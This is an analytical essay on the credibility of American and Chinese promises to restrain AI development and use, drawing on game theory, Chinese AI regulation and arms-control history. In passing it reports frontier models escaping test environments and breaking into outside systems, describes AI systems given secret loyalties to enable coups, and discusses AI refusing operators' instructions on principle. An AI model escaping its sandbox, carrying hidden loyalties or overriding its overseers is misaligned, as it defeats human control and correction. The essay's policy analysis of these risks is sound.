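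This gap is a serious problem for preventing loss of control. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned that frontier models had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems during safety tests (Global Times, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*). A Chinese company running the same kind of test on an unreleased model would not yet have had to show the model to the CAC. Registration would therefore not have prevented the break-in, though other laws could punish the company afterwards.

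Ethical review rules issued in March 2026 may cover part of the gap. They require organisations whose AI work carries ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. Certain high-risk projects that affect behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. But each committee belongs to the organisation it reviews, and a model that can break into computer networks would not clearly require the expert review.

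The registration rules also do not cover the armed forces or the security services when they use AI internally, because they are not offering a service to the public. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped to issue the 2023 measures, so one of the state's likely users of AI is also one of its regulators. China has made at least one promise about military AI, when it agreed with the United States to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Registering chatbots does not show whether the Chinese military is keeping that promise.

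Chinese policy on loss of control has moved back and forth. A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks. Bit Wise lists these as deception, self-replication, self-modification, and the creation of malware or biological and chemical weapons. The document did not explain how to test for these risks, and the draft national standard released three months later dropped the reference to them.

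Official concern has grown again since then. Xi Jinping has told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, that AI could bring unprecedented risks. A safety association and company pledges appeared around the start of 2025. The government's non-binding AI safety framework now includes the risk that an advanced system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. More detailed work still concentrates on nearer-term problems. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that a report on AI agents by the main standards body dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, although it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy.

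Chinese regulators have tested models for political content before launch since 2023, and have since begun to plan for loss of control. Tegmark's argument would suggest that they would address loss of control first. Officials most likely started with the threat they already understood, and Sheehan thinks they have since used the same regulatory tools for other purposes. It may well be easier to add a test for dangerous abilities to an existing system of compulsory testing than to build one from scratch.

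### Who can hold the party to its word

The main objection to this view is that, although the party can control companies, it is unclear who can control the party. The economist Roger Myerson analyzed this problem formally in "The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State" (2008). A leader competing for power attracts the supporters he needs by promising them rewards, but once he has won, he is tempted to break those promises.

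In Myerson's model, a ruler can recruit more support if he gives his supporters the means to bring him down. Suppose he has promised 5 units of reward to each of ten generals. Their support keeps him safe, but each additional general matters less, and the tenth is worth only 3 units to him. The ruler gains by cheating the tenth general, who can foresee this and will not join him. Now suppose the generals meet in a council and will all desert a ruler who cheats any of them. The ruler would then lose his throne if he cheated the tenth general, so the general can believe his promise.

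Milan Svolik draws a related conclusion from the history of dictatorships in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He argues that no independent authority in a dictatorship can enforce agreements among its leaders, so the dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to remove him. The threat is real, since coups ousted about two-thirds of the authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. But a dictator who gathers enough power can make rebellion hopeless, and then formal rules no longer bind him.

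China's recent history fits this pattern. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms. This was the clearest written restriction on how long one person could rule, although it never applied to the party leadership, which is the more powerful post. The limit would have barred Xi from a third term as president, but the national legislature abolished it in March 2018 by 2,958 votes to two, and no institution defended it. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022.

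A foreign government that receives a promise from Beijing is in a worse position than Myerson's tenth general, because it has no seat on any council. It could still benefit if powerful people in China had their own reasons to want the promise kept, as the landowners in Britain's Parliament had reasons to protect the government's creditors. Such people may exist in the party, but they can't sue or publish evidence of a broken promise, and opposing the leader openly could end their careers. Regulators are no help either, because they answer to the leaders who made the promise.

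### How bad news travels

Leaders who want to keep their safety promise still need to know when something has gone wrong. Officials in China owe their promotions to their superiors, so they have a reason to hide failures, and censorship silences many of the people who might expose them. Two epidemics show how failures can stay hidden.

The first known SARS patients fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. Provincial officials told the public little until February 2003, when they announced 305 cases. On 3 April, the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of 60 in one hospital and wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his letter. *Time* magazine published his account a few days later. On 20 April, the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339, and the party dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

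China then built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. *The New York Times* later reported that when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local officials instead of using the system as intended. On 3 January 2020, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. On 14 January, the country's top health official privately told provincial officials that the situation was severe, according to documents that the Associated Press obtained. The public did not learn until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Three days later, the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

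These cases give some support to defenders of one-party control. Once China's leadership acted, it did so on a scale that few other governments could have managed, and the delay before it acted fell from about five months in 2003 to about three weeks in 2020. But even after the SARS reforms, the system still failed where a local official had to choose between reporting bad news and pleasing his superiors. Three weeks would also be a long delay in responding to an AI agent that can copy itself between computers.

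Local officials face the same choice with AI companies, because provinces compete to host them. An official whose province is home to a famous laboratory would be reluctant to tell Beijing that the laboratory's model had escaped. The 2023 measures require inspectors to keep any commercial and state secrets they learn confidential. Most countries have similar rules, but in China no opposition politician or independent newspaper is likely to find out what the inspectors saw.

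Outsiders can check some Chinese models without relying on the party, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and examine. British researchers were therefore able to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 themselves, and they announced that it had bypassed their test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' parameters private, which makes those models harder to check. However, open release also weakens the state control that this view relies on, because Beijing can't recall a model from computers abroad. Outsiders also learn nothing from released models about those that remain secret.

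### Where the party's interest stops

Supporters of the Chinese approach have a good reply to Myerson and Svolik. A promise needs outside enforcement only if its maker might want to break it. If the party would lose power along with everyone else when AI escaped human control, it will keep its safety promise out of self-interest.

The reply is that the party should insist on a safety step whenever the expected loss from skipping it is greater than what China would gain. The expected loss is the added chance that the party loses control of an AI system, multiplied by what the party would lose if that happened. If losing control would do the party a thousand times as much harm as skipping the step would do China good, the party should insist on the step whenever skipping it adds more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control.

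The argument is strong, but it depends on the leaders' estimates of p and g. The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, which implies a low estimate of p. Officials who hide accidents would lower that estimate further. Falling behind the United States raises g, and the softened rules of 2023 suggest that the party responds to this.

Washington shares this interest, and Tegmark hopes that both governments will impose safety standards on their own companies for their own protection. Sheehan proposes a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". He wants officials from the two countries to compare testing methods without having to rely on each other's good faith, because they can tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. On this account, China's safety promise is credible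 to the extent that its leaders understand the danger, and one-party rule matters mainly because it helps them act on that understanding.

None of this makes a promise of restraint more credible, because an AI system that obeys the party is also a better weapon. If an AI lead allowed China's leaders to disable American defences, or to take Taiwan without heavy losses, their interest in survival would not clearly be a reason for restraint. It might be a reason to use the lead, because many of them regard the United States as the main foreign threat to party rule. A body independent of the leaders would have to enforce any promise not to use such a lead, and China has no such body.

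## The view that advanced AI would weaken any government's promises

Courts, voters, allies and trading partners can restrain a government because it needs something from them. If advanced AI let a government do without them, they could no longer hold it to its promises, whether it was a democracy or a one-party state. People who hold this view think the differences between American and Chinese institutions matter less than how AI will change the balance of power between and within states.

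### When the gain outgrows the penalty

The power shift problem is that penalties that restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made it far stronger. According to Patell and Guest, a government that would like to dominate its rival keeps a promise not to do so only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain.

Suppose the United States promises not to use AI to disable China's defences, and that breaking this promise would cost it $300 billion in lost trade and damaged alliances. An attack today would gain it little, because China could resist and recover. A large AI lead could change that. With invented figures:

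| | Today | With a large AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise | $100 billion | $5,000 billion |
| Penalty | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Net result of breaking it | –$200 billion | +$4,700 billion |

The penalty is the same in both cases, but it would have to be almost 17 times as large to deter the stronger state. It would also hurt a larger economy less, since a loss of $300 billion is 1% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's today, but 0.1% of one ten times as large.

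Other countries might not be able to impose the penalty. States usually punish one another by refusing to trade or cooperate later, which works only if the offender will still need them. One of the kings in North and Weingast's study would have lost his reason to repay his loans if he had found enough gold under his palace that he never needed to borrow again. Patell and Guest think America's reputation would still suffer somewhat, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals peacefully, but they doubt this alone would deter it.

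A rival also can't learn much from a government's good behaviour before the shift. A government that plans to attack later needs its rival to stay calm until its AI is ready, so it has at least as much reason as a peaceful government to make promises and accept sacrifices. If the United States made such a sacrifice in 2026, Chinese leaders would learn little about what it would do with a decisive lead in 2030.

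Advanced AI would weaken the safety promise less, because the penalty for breaking it grows with the power of the AI. If a government loses control of an AI system that can defeat foreign armies, the system can probably defeat that government's army too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this point in *The Manhattan Trap* against Americans who want their country to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual work. But they also argue that AI would give one country a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A race would make control even harder by drawing resources away from research on it. A government could therefore be unable to keep its safety promise even if it sincerely wanted to.

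### When intentions change

The second difficulty is the type shift problem: a state's intentions can change with its leaders or with its power. Game theorists call a player's hidden preferences its "type", and their standard models of promises and threats assume that this type stays fixed. But elections replace presidents, and the same president may want different things in his second term. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect American intentions to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so no one's past conduct could show rivals that this expectation is wrong.

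In the model Patell and Guest use, a frightened rival compares what it would lose by starting a war now with the risk of being dominated if it waits. If it would lose c from war and V from being dominated, it prefers to wait only while the chance of domination is no more than c/V. For example, if China would lose 20 units from war and 100 from being dominated, it would tolerate a risk of up to 20%.

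Now suppose that the current president is certain to keep his promise, but each election has a 10% chance of producing a successor who would use a decisive AI lead against China. The chance of at least one such successor is 10% over one election, 19% over two and 27% over three (1 – 0.9³). The promise could therefore keep the risk below China's threshold over two elections but not over three.

Regular elections, which count in America's favour elsewhere in this debate, are a weakness here because a new president can abandon the last one's promises. China's long-serving leaders can change their minds too. An American promise written into law would bind the next president too, but only while presidents still depend on the people who carry out the law.

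### People who can refuse

A judge who rules against a president relies on officials to obey the ruling, and a president who wants to defy the judge needs officials and soldiers to help him. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Elite troops refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the massacre went ahead. Such refusals don't always stop a leader, but leaders in both democratic and authoritarian states have had to worry about them.

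*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, explains how automation would weaken this check. Today, if a government antagonises its police, intelligence services and armed forces too much, or does too much harm to the people they come from, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Citizens can also protest or, as a last resort, revolt. AI could do much of the security forces' work and help a state predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

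A coup might then need very few people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about how AI companies use their own unreleased systems, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. With nobody supervising them, they gradually use the model to gain power for themselves.

In a 2025 study, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the government and the armed forces later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons. Foreign governments are a danger too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber attack on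 an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas most other attacks would only disable it.

The same change would remove one of the few restraints on a Chinese leader. In Myerson's model, a ruler keeps his promise to the tenth general because all the generals could desert him together if he broke it. A ruler with an automated army would not need generals, so their desertion would not threaten him.

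American laws can also depend on people in ways lawmakers did not intend. A 2014 bill that did not pass would have required presidents to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or seems likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest note that an attack by AI-derived weapons could fall outside this definition, since it might involve no soldiers and end within days.

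### What racing does to oversight

Americans who want their country to win a race to superintelligence often say that winning would protect liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system able to overpower other states would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Those controllers might be one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, and democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence.

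They argue that racing increases this danger because the winner would have to build the system quickly, in secret and without public input. Some secrecy would be hard to avoid, since a project that failed to guard its research would lose its lead to spies. But keeping research secret from China also keeps information from legislators and reporters, which weakens the checks that are supposed to reassure China.

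Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, because supporters of racing assume it. They argue that racing is a bad idea even then. The domestic danger requires a weaker assumption. A president would need to overcome a nuclear arsenal to dominate China, but he would mainly need enough reliable help to ignore Congress and the courts, because he already commands the strongest armed forces in the country. AI could therefore weaken the checks on a president well before it gave the United States a decisive advantage abroad.

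### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that very capable AI could undermine the protection a country seems to get from having many separate checks, where one may work if another fails. He divides accountability into three parts: overseers can see what an institution does, make it explain itself, and punish it. In ordinary institutions these parts can fail separately. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning, but its governors still have to testify to legislators, and politicians can still decline to reappoint them.

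All three parts depend on overseers who can judge the institution's performance for themselves. Legislators can do this for a central bank because their own economists can tell them whether inflation is on target. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they might not understand its records or explanations, and so wouldn't know when to punish it.

Suppose a country has three checks on its government, and each has a 30% chance of missing a broken promise. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7% (0.3³). If all three rely on the same team of experts, and that team misses it 30% of the time, the chance is 30%, the same as with a single check.

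Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI that holds public authority itself, a more extreme case than a president or a company using AI, but his argument still applies by analogy. The different interests of a court, a Senate committee and a newspaper would matter little if they all had to ask the same few company engineers what a model could do, because one false answer could mislead all of them. A fairly ordinary remedy would be to give each body its own experts and its own access to the model. This would stop working only if the AI became too complex for any human expert to judge.

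### How much reassurance a rival needs

The argument about power between states is strongest if AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that it can, partly because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a rival's retaliation to an acceptable level. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, so an attack that disabled 99% of them would still leave six. An American president would need to be confident of doing better than that on the first attempt.

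Katzke and Futerman also explain that gradual gains in military power would not be enough, because other states could build similar systems, steal the research or attack the project before it was finished.

Chinese leaders can therefore doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it to threaten China's survival. The risk they face is the product of the three chances. Suppose they see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it if so, and an 80% chance that it would then use it against China. The overall risk is 28%, which is above the 20% threshold in the earlier example. If American institutions led them to lower the last figure from 80% to 50%, the risk would fall to 17.5% and they would prefer to wait. If they were certain of the first two points,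 the last figure would have to be 20% or less for them to wait.

This is the best reply to the power shift problem. It means the type of government still matters, because American courts and elections could make misuse seem less likely even though they can't rule it out.

The reply may weaken over time, however. If AI keeps improving, Chinese leaders may become more confident that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will get one. Reassurance that was sufficient in 2026 could then fail even though American politics had not changed. A risk too small to justify a war could also be large enough to make China speed up its own AI development.

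### How long a lead lasts

Patell and Guest also suggest that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary. If so, a promise of restraint only has to last until China catches up or finds some other source of strength. With Chinese models six to nine months behind, that might not seem long.

But a lead that stays the same length in time can still grow in size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this happens when growth is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose two countries follow the same path one year apart, and that AI capability doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third:

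| End of year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

The follower is never more than a year behind, but the leader goes from being twice as capable as the follower to eight times as capable. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay at two.

Even if China would catch up within a year, it matters whether the United States could do something irreversible in that time, such as disabling China's nuclear forces or data centres. If it could, the lead would be temporary only if the United States chose not to use it. The reply therefore adds little to the doubt about whether a decisive advantage is possible. It is more convincing if progress is slow, because the leader would then gain less by acting before its rival caught up.

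### AI for the overseers

AI could also help the people who check governments. A congressional committee could use it to search millions of documents that its staff would never have time to read, and an inspector could use one AI system to look for hidden loyalties in another. Rost notes that several AI systems with different goals might check one another. He also thinks better tools for examining the inside of AI models could solve the problem of hidden reasoning, but not the problem of reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw it all.

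For this to work, overseers need AI nearly as good as the AI they oversee. A committee using last year's model may have little chance of effectively overseeing an agency using this year's. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep their best systems to themselves, and giving more people access makes those systems easier to steal or misuse.

The AI systems themselves could be a check. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers refusing illegal orders, and suggest that a superintelligent system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Refusal by AI systems could be more reliable than refusal by people. In 1989 the Chinese government could replace General Xu with a commander who obeyed, but every copy of an AI system might refuse. However, whoever controls the system could retrain it, and Patell and Guest point out that users often get AI systems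 to do things their developers tried to prevent. Making the principles permanent would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct a mistake in them.

These possibilities are more useful to the United States than to China. Congress and the courts have their own legal authority, so they could use AI to examine a president's actions even if he objected. In China, overseers answer to the party, so AI could make the party's safety promise more reliable by helping it watch companies, but it would not help anyone watch the party itself. The American advantage depends on Congress securing access to capable AI, and the right to inspect the government's own systems, while a president still needs its cooperation.

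## Whether democracies keep their promises to rivals

Governments have often made promises to one another and later had reason to break them, so some of these arguments can be tested against history. Political scientists have studied promises to help allies, threats to punish enemies, and assurances to leave enemies alone. The restraint promise belongs to the last group. There is much more research on alliances and threats than on assurances, but a country that keeps its promises to allies won't necessarily keep its promises to enemies.

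### Promises to allies

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances vary widely. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that allies joined a partner's war only 27% of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell objected in 2000 that many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, so an ally that stays out of some other war has not broken its word. They read the treaties, counted only wars between 1816 and 1944 in which an obligation applied, and found that states kept their promises about 75% of the time. Alliances may be even more reliable than this, because aggressors prefer to attack countries whose allies they expect to stay out of the war.

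Leeds used similar data in 2003 to study which states break their promises. Democracies broke theirs less often than other states did. States were more likely to break a promise if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed, as the power shift problem would predict. However, the data end in 1944, when there had been few democracies and no nuclear weapons.

Elections regularly bring in leaders with different aims, who may not keep their predecessors' commitments. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between 1919 and 1989. They found that states were more likely to abandon an alliance when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had, but that democratic institutions weakened this effect. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests,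 Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, explain that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course.

Trade disputes, which often involve competitors, show a similar pattern. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly raises the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization. In a democracy it doesn't, and may even lower the risk. But democratic leaders are more likely to file complaints, and a complaint is only one government's accusation that another broke the rules.

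In 2004, however, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch analysed alliances and military interventions and found that democracies were no more reliable than other states, and perhaps less so. They argued that majorities are unstable, so the voters who welcome an alliance in peacetime may not be the ones who decide years later whether to fight for it. Few wars test an alliance, so researchers can reach opposite results by classifying a modest number of cases differently.

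The finding about new leaders is probably the most useful one in this literature for the AI debate, because it suggests that elections alone need not make a country's promises short-lived. But alliances have defenders at home. A president who broke a promise to Japan could lose military bases and would anger members of Congress who value the alliance, while breaking a promise to China might please those same members.

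### Threats to enemies

Research on threats once seemed to support the idea that audience costs make democracies more believable. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) found that this evidence was weak. The standard data sets contained few successful democratic threats and many incidents in which nobody had threatened anything. If one country's navy seized a foreign fishing boat and the other country did not respond with force, some studies would count this as an effective threat. Downes and Sechser instead examined about 210 demands that states made between 1918 and 2001 and backed with a threat of force. Among these, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

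The success of a threat, which is their measure, is also only a rough guide to its credibility, because a government can believe a threat and still refuse to give in. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) argue that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, which are especially likely to lead to war, so their leaders can choose more carefully when to make a public threat. Studies that ignore this are likely to be biased.

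Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that earlier studies were wrong to treat all autocracies alike. Like an elected leader, a dictator can be punished for backing down if senior officials can see that he has done so and can act together to remove him. When she separated autocracies by type, democracies were no better than most of them at showing resolve in military disputes. The autocracies that did worse were mainly "personalist" regimes, in which the leader can keep the elite from organising against him, and certain monarchies. New democracies and unstable autocracies also did badly, because outsiders could not tell whether anyone was in a position to punish the leader.

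Under collective party leadership, China was the kind of autocracy that does well in this account. China is harder to classify now that it has abolished the presidential term limit. If senior officials can no longer remove Xi, his public threats and promises should have become less credible.

Democracies also differ from one another. Potter and Baum analysed military disputes over 35 years and found that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only if the country has both widespread media and a strong opposition. The estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* also link audience costs to a free press and to the rules for appointing or removing the executive. The United States has all of these, at least outside its classified programmes.

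It is also unclear whether foreigners give democracies credit for any of this. In an experiment reported in *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, 1,404 Americans recognised that a foreign leader who backed down would suffer politically at home. But how much they expected him to suffer did not depend on whether his country was a democracy. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they will not find an American president's promise more believable just because he faces voters.

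### Assurances to enemies

Assurances can matter even when one country is threatening another, because a country that expects to suffer whether or not it gives in has no reason to give in. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem that whatever makes a threat more credible also makes it harder to believe that the threatening state will hold back if the target gives in. He notes that strong states get what they demand only about a third of the time, and argues that the target's fear of being punished anyway is often the reason.

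Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this with a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Each respondent imagined advising the American government in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands administered by Japan, and China's leader promised peaceful relations in return. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

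The table shows how much each change altered the average answer. The first two columns of results use a scale from 0 to 4, and the last uses a four-step scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger than the United States | +0.40 | –0.18 | –0.18 |
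| China kept its earlier deal | No clear effect | +0.34 | –0.29 |

Power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. But the effect was modest, with belief in the assurance rising from 1.72 to 2.06, or from slight distrust to about even odds.

This is the closest experiment to the AI case, and it suggests that an AI lead would make American assurances harder to believe. But it has considerable limits. The participants were ordinary Americans judging China, and Chinese officials judging the United States might react differently. The story also involved regional military superiority, a much smaller advantage than a decisive strategic one. Cebul and colleagues did not vary the type of government and left the question of whether democracies' assurances are more credible to future research,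 so the experiment does not test the main claim about American institutions.

The Vietnam example also combined a broken agreement with aggressive behaviour. Takei (2025), whose survey experiment Patell and Guest cite, tried to separate them. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a large future military build-up by either China or Japan. Some also learned that it went against the country's earlier commitment to peace. This reduced the share of people who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points and Japan's by five, though the fall for Japan could have been due to chance. People's willingness to work with either government did not clearly fall.

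People seem to judge a rival's broken promise more harshly than an ally's. If this is also true in China, a broken American promise would damage American credibility more there than in Germany or Japan, and allies' continued trust would be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders believe.

Evidence is mixed on whether voters would punish a broken promise. In a 2015 experiment, Jack Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. A later attempt to repeat it did not find this effect.

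Voters could still have a selfish reason to remove a president who cheats. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models foreign governments that refuse to cooperate with a leader they have caught cheating until he leaves office. Citizens then replace him if they would lose more from the missing cooperation than from removing him. This could protect even a promise to an unpopular rival, provided the rival can detect the cheating and still has something worth withholding, as China does today with trade and rare minerals.

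### Soviet biological weapons

The most serious known case of secret cheating on an arms agreement was by an autocracy, the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an organisation that did civilian medical work and secretly developed weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

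Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed.

The United States had behaved much better. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the government kept this promise by destroying its stocks. Yet this sacrifice failed to convince the people it most needed to convince. Ken Alibek, once the deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had hidden their programme more carefully.

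American secrecy about biological work did not last as long. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the work as defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it might violate the convention. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001, about four years after it began. The project was much smaller than the Soviet programme, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that American reporters can uncover work that Soviet reporters could not.

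### Iran, Libya and the INF Treaty

American presidents have more often left agreements openly. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. International inspectors reported that it was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions.

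President Obama did not submit the nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and before it was finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could cancel it. In this case the opposition gave a rival accurate information about how weak the promise was. But the warning didn't protect Iran, which had already given up much of its bargaining power by the time Trump withdrew from the deal.

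The withdrawal also damaged American interests. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%; the deal allowed 3.67%. American aircraft bombed three of its nuclear sites in June 2025. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) uses the earlier negotiations with Iran to show that demands depend on credible assurances as well as threats. A friendly president can't supply that credibility alone. *A certain gamble* (2023) makes the related argument that rivalries end when a rival's governing institutions change, not just its leaders' preferences.

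Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. According to Cebul and colleagues, he asked more than once for a promise that Washington would not try to overthrow him, and American officials gave it. In 2011 he used force against an uprising, and the United Nations Security Council, with China abstaining, authorised military action to protect civilians. The United States and its allies then bombed Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him that October.

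Cebul and colleagues think the United States arguably broke its assurances to Gaddafi. American officials could answer that they had never promised to protect him from his own people or to ignore attacks on civilians. But a ruler who wants to stay alive will care more about the result than about this distinction. North Korea's government concluded at the time that the disarmament agreement had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. The intervention came under a different president and in circumstances nobody had foreseen in 2003, so the original assurance could have been sincere.

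The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. Each side inspected the other until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew in August.

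The United States openly withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of secretly violating it. If the accusation was right, as NATO governments agreed it was, the United States had a much better reason to leave this treaty than to leave the Iran nuclear deal. But American officials also wanted to be free to match China's missiles, since China had never joined the treaty. Less than three weeks after leaving, the United States tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned.

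The INF Treaty also weakens the argument that making a promise part of American law secures it. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, but Trump withdrew from it without asking Congress for a vote. Presidents have claimed the power to leave treaties on their own, and no court has stopped them. An ordinary statute gives a rival better protection, because a president cannot repeal it.

### Cheating and withdrawal

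Secret cheating is usually more dangerous to a rival than open withdrawal, because it leaves the rival no time to respond. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more capable AI models. If the United States then gives six months' notice that it will resume, China can prepare to resume on the same day. But if one country cheats in secret for three years and its models double in capability each year, they will be eight times as capable as those of a rival that kept its word.

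This comparison favours the United States. A large secret project would need thousands of engineers, and some of them might talk to reporters or members of Congress. But a classified project could stay secret for a few years, which might be long enough.

The comparison changes when the promise concerns how a country will use a lead it already has. Notice of withdrawal helps a rival only if it has time to respond before the withdrawal takes effect. If American AI could disable China's defences and China needed two years to build better ones, six months' notice would be too short for China to protect itself and would give it a reason to attack first. Open withdrawal, where the American record is worst, could then be as dangerous as cheating.

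China's leaders should therefore worry most about secret cheating while the two countries are fairly close in AI, and equally about secret cheating and withdrawal if one country gains a decisive lead. A free press helps mainly with secret cheating. It might also give early warning that a president was thinking of withdrawing, as it did with Iran, but that warning would not give China a way to stop him.

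### What China could expect

These four cases are famous because the promises failed, so they can't show how often American promises to rivals fail in general. The United States has kept others. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and his successors kept that pledge for the rest of the Cold War. He also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which were gone by the following April. Neither promise required the United States to give up much, and the Soviet Union could have retaliated if Kennedy had broken them.

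American assurances to China have a weaker record. In the autumn of 1950, the United States tried to persuade China that the American war in Korea did not threaten it. After American forces crossed into North Korea that October, Mao decided that war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed later American promises of restraint, according to research that Cebul and colleagues cite. In 1982, the United States told China that it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, though President Reagan privately treated this as conditional on China's peaceful conduct. In 1992, while campaigning for re-election, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan.

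China has similar problems. Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but it had reportedly placed missiles there by 2018. Americans have good reasons to doubt Chinese assurances, but those reasons do not make American assurances more credible to Chinese officials.

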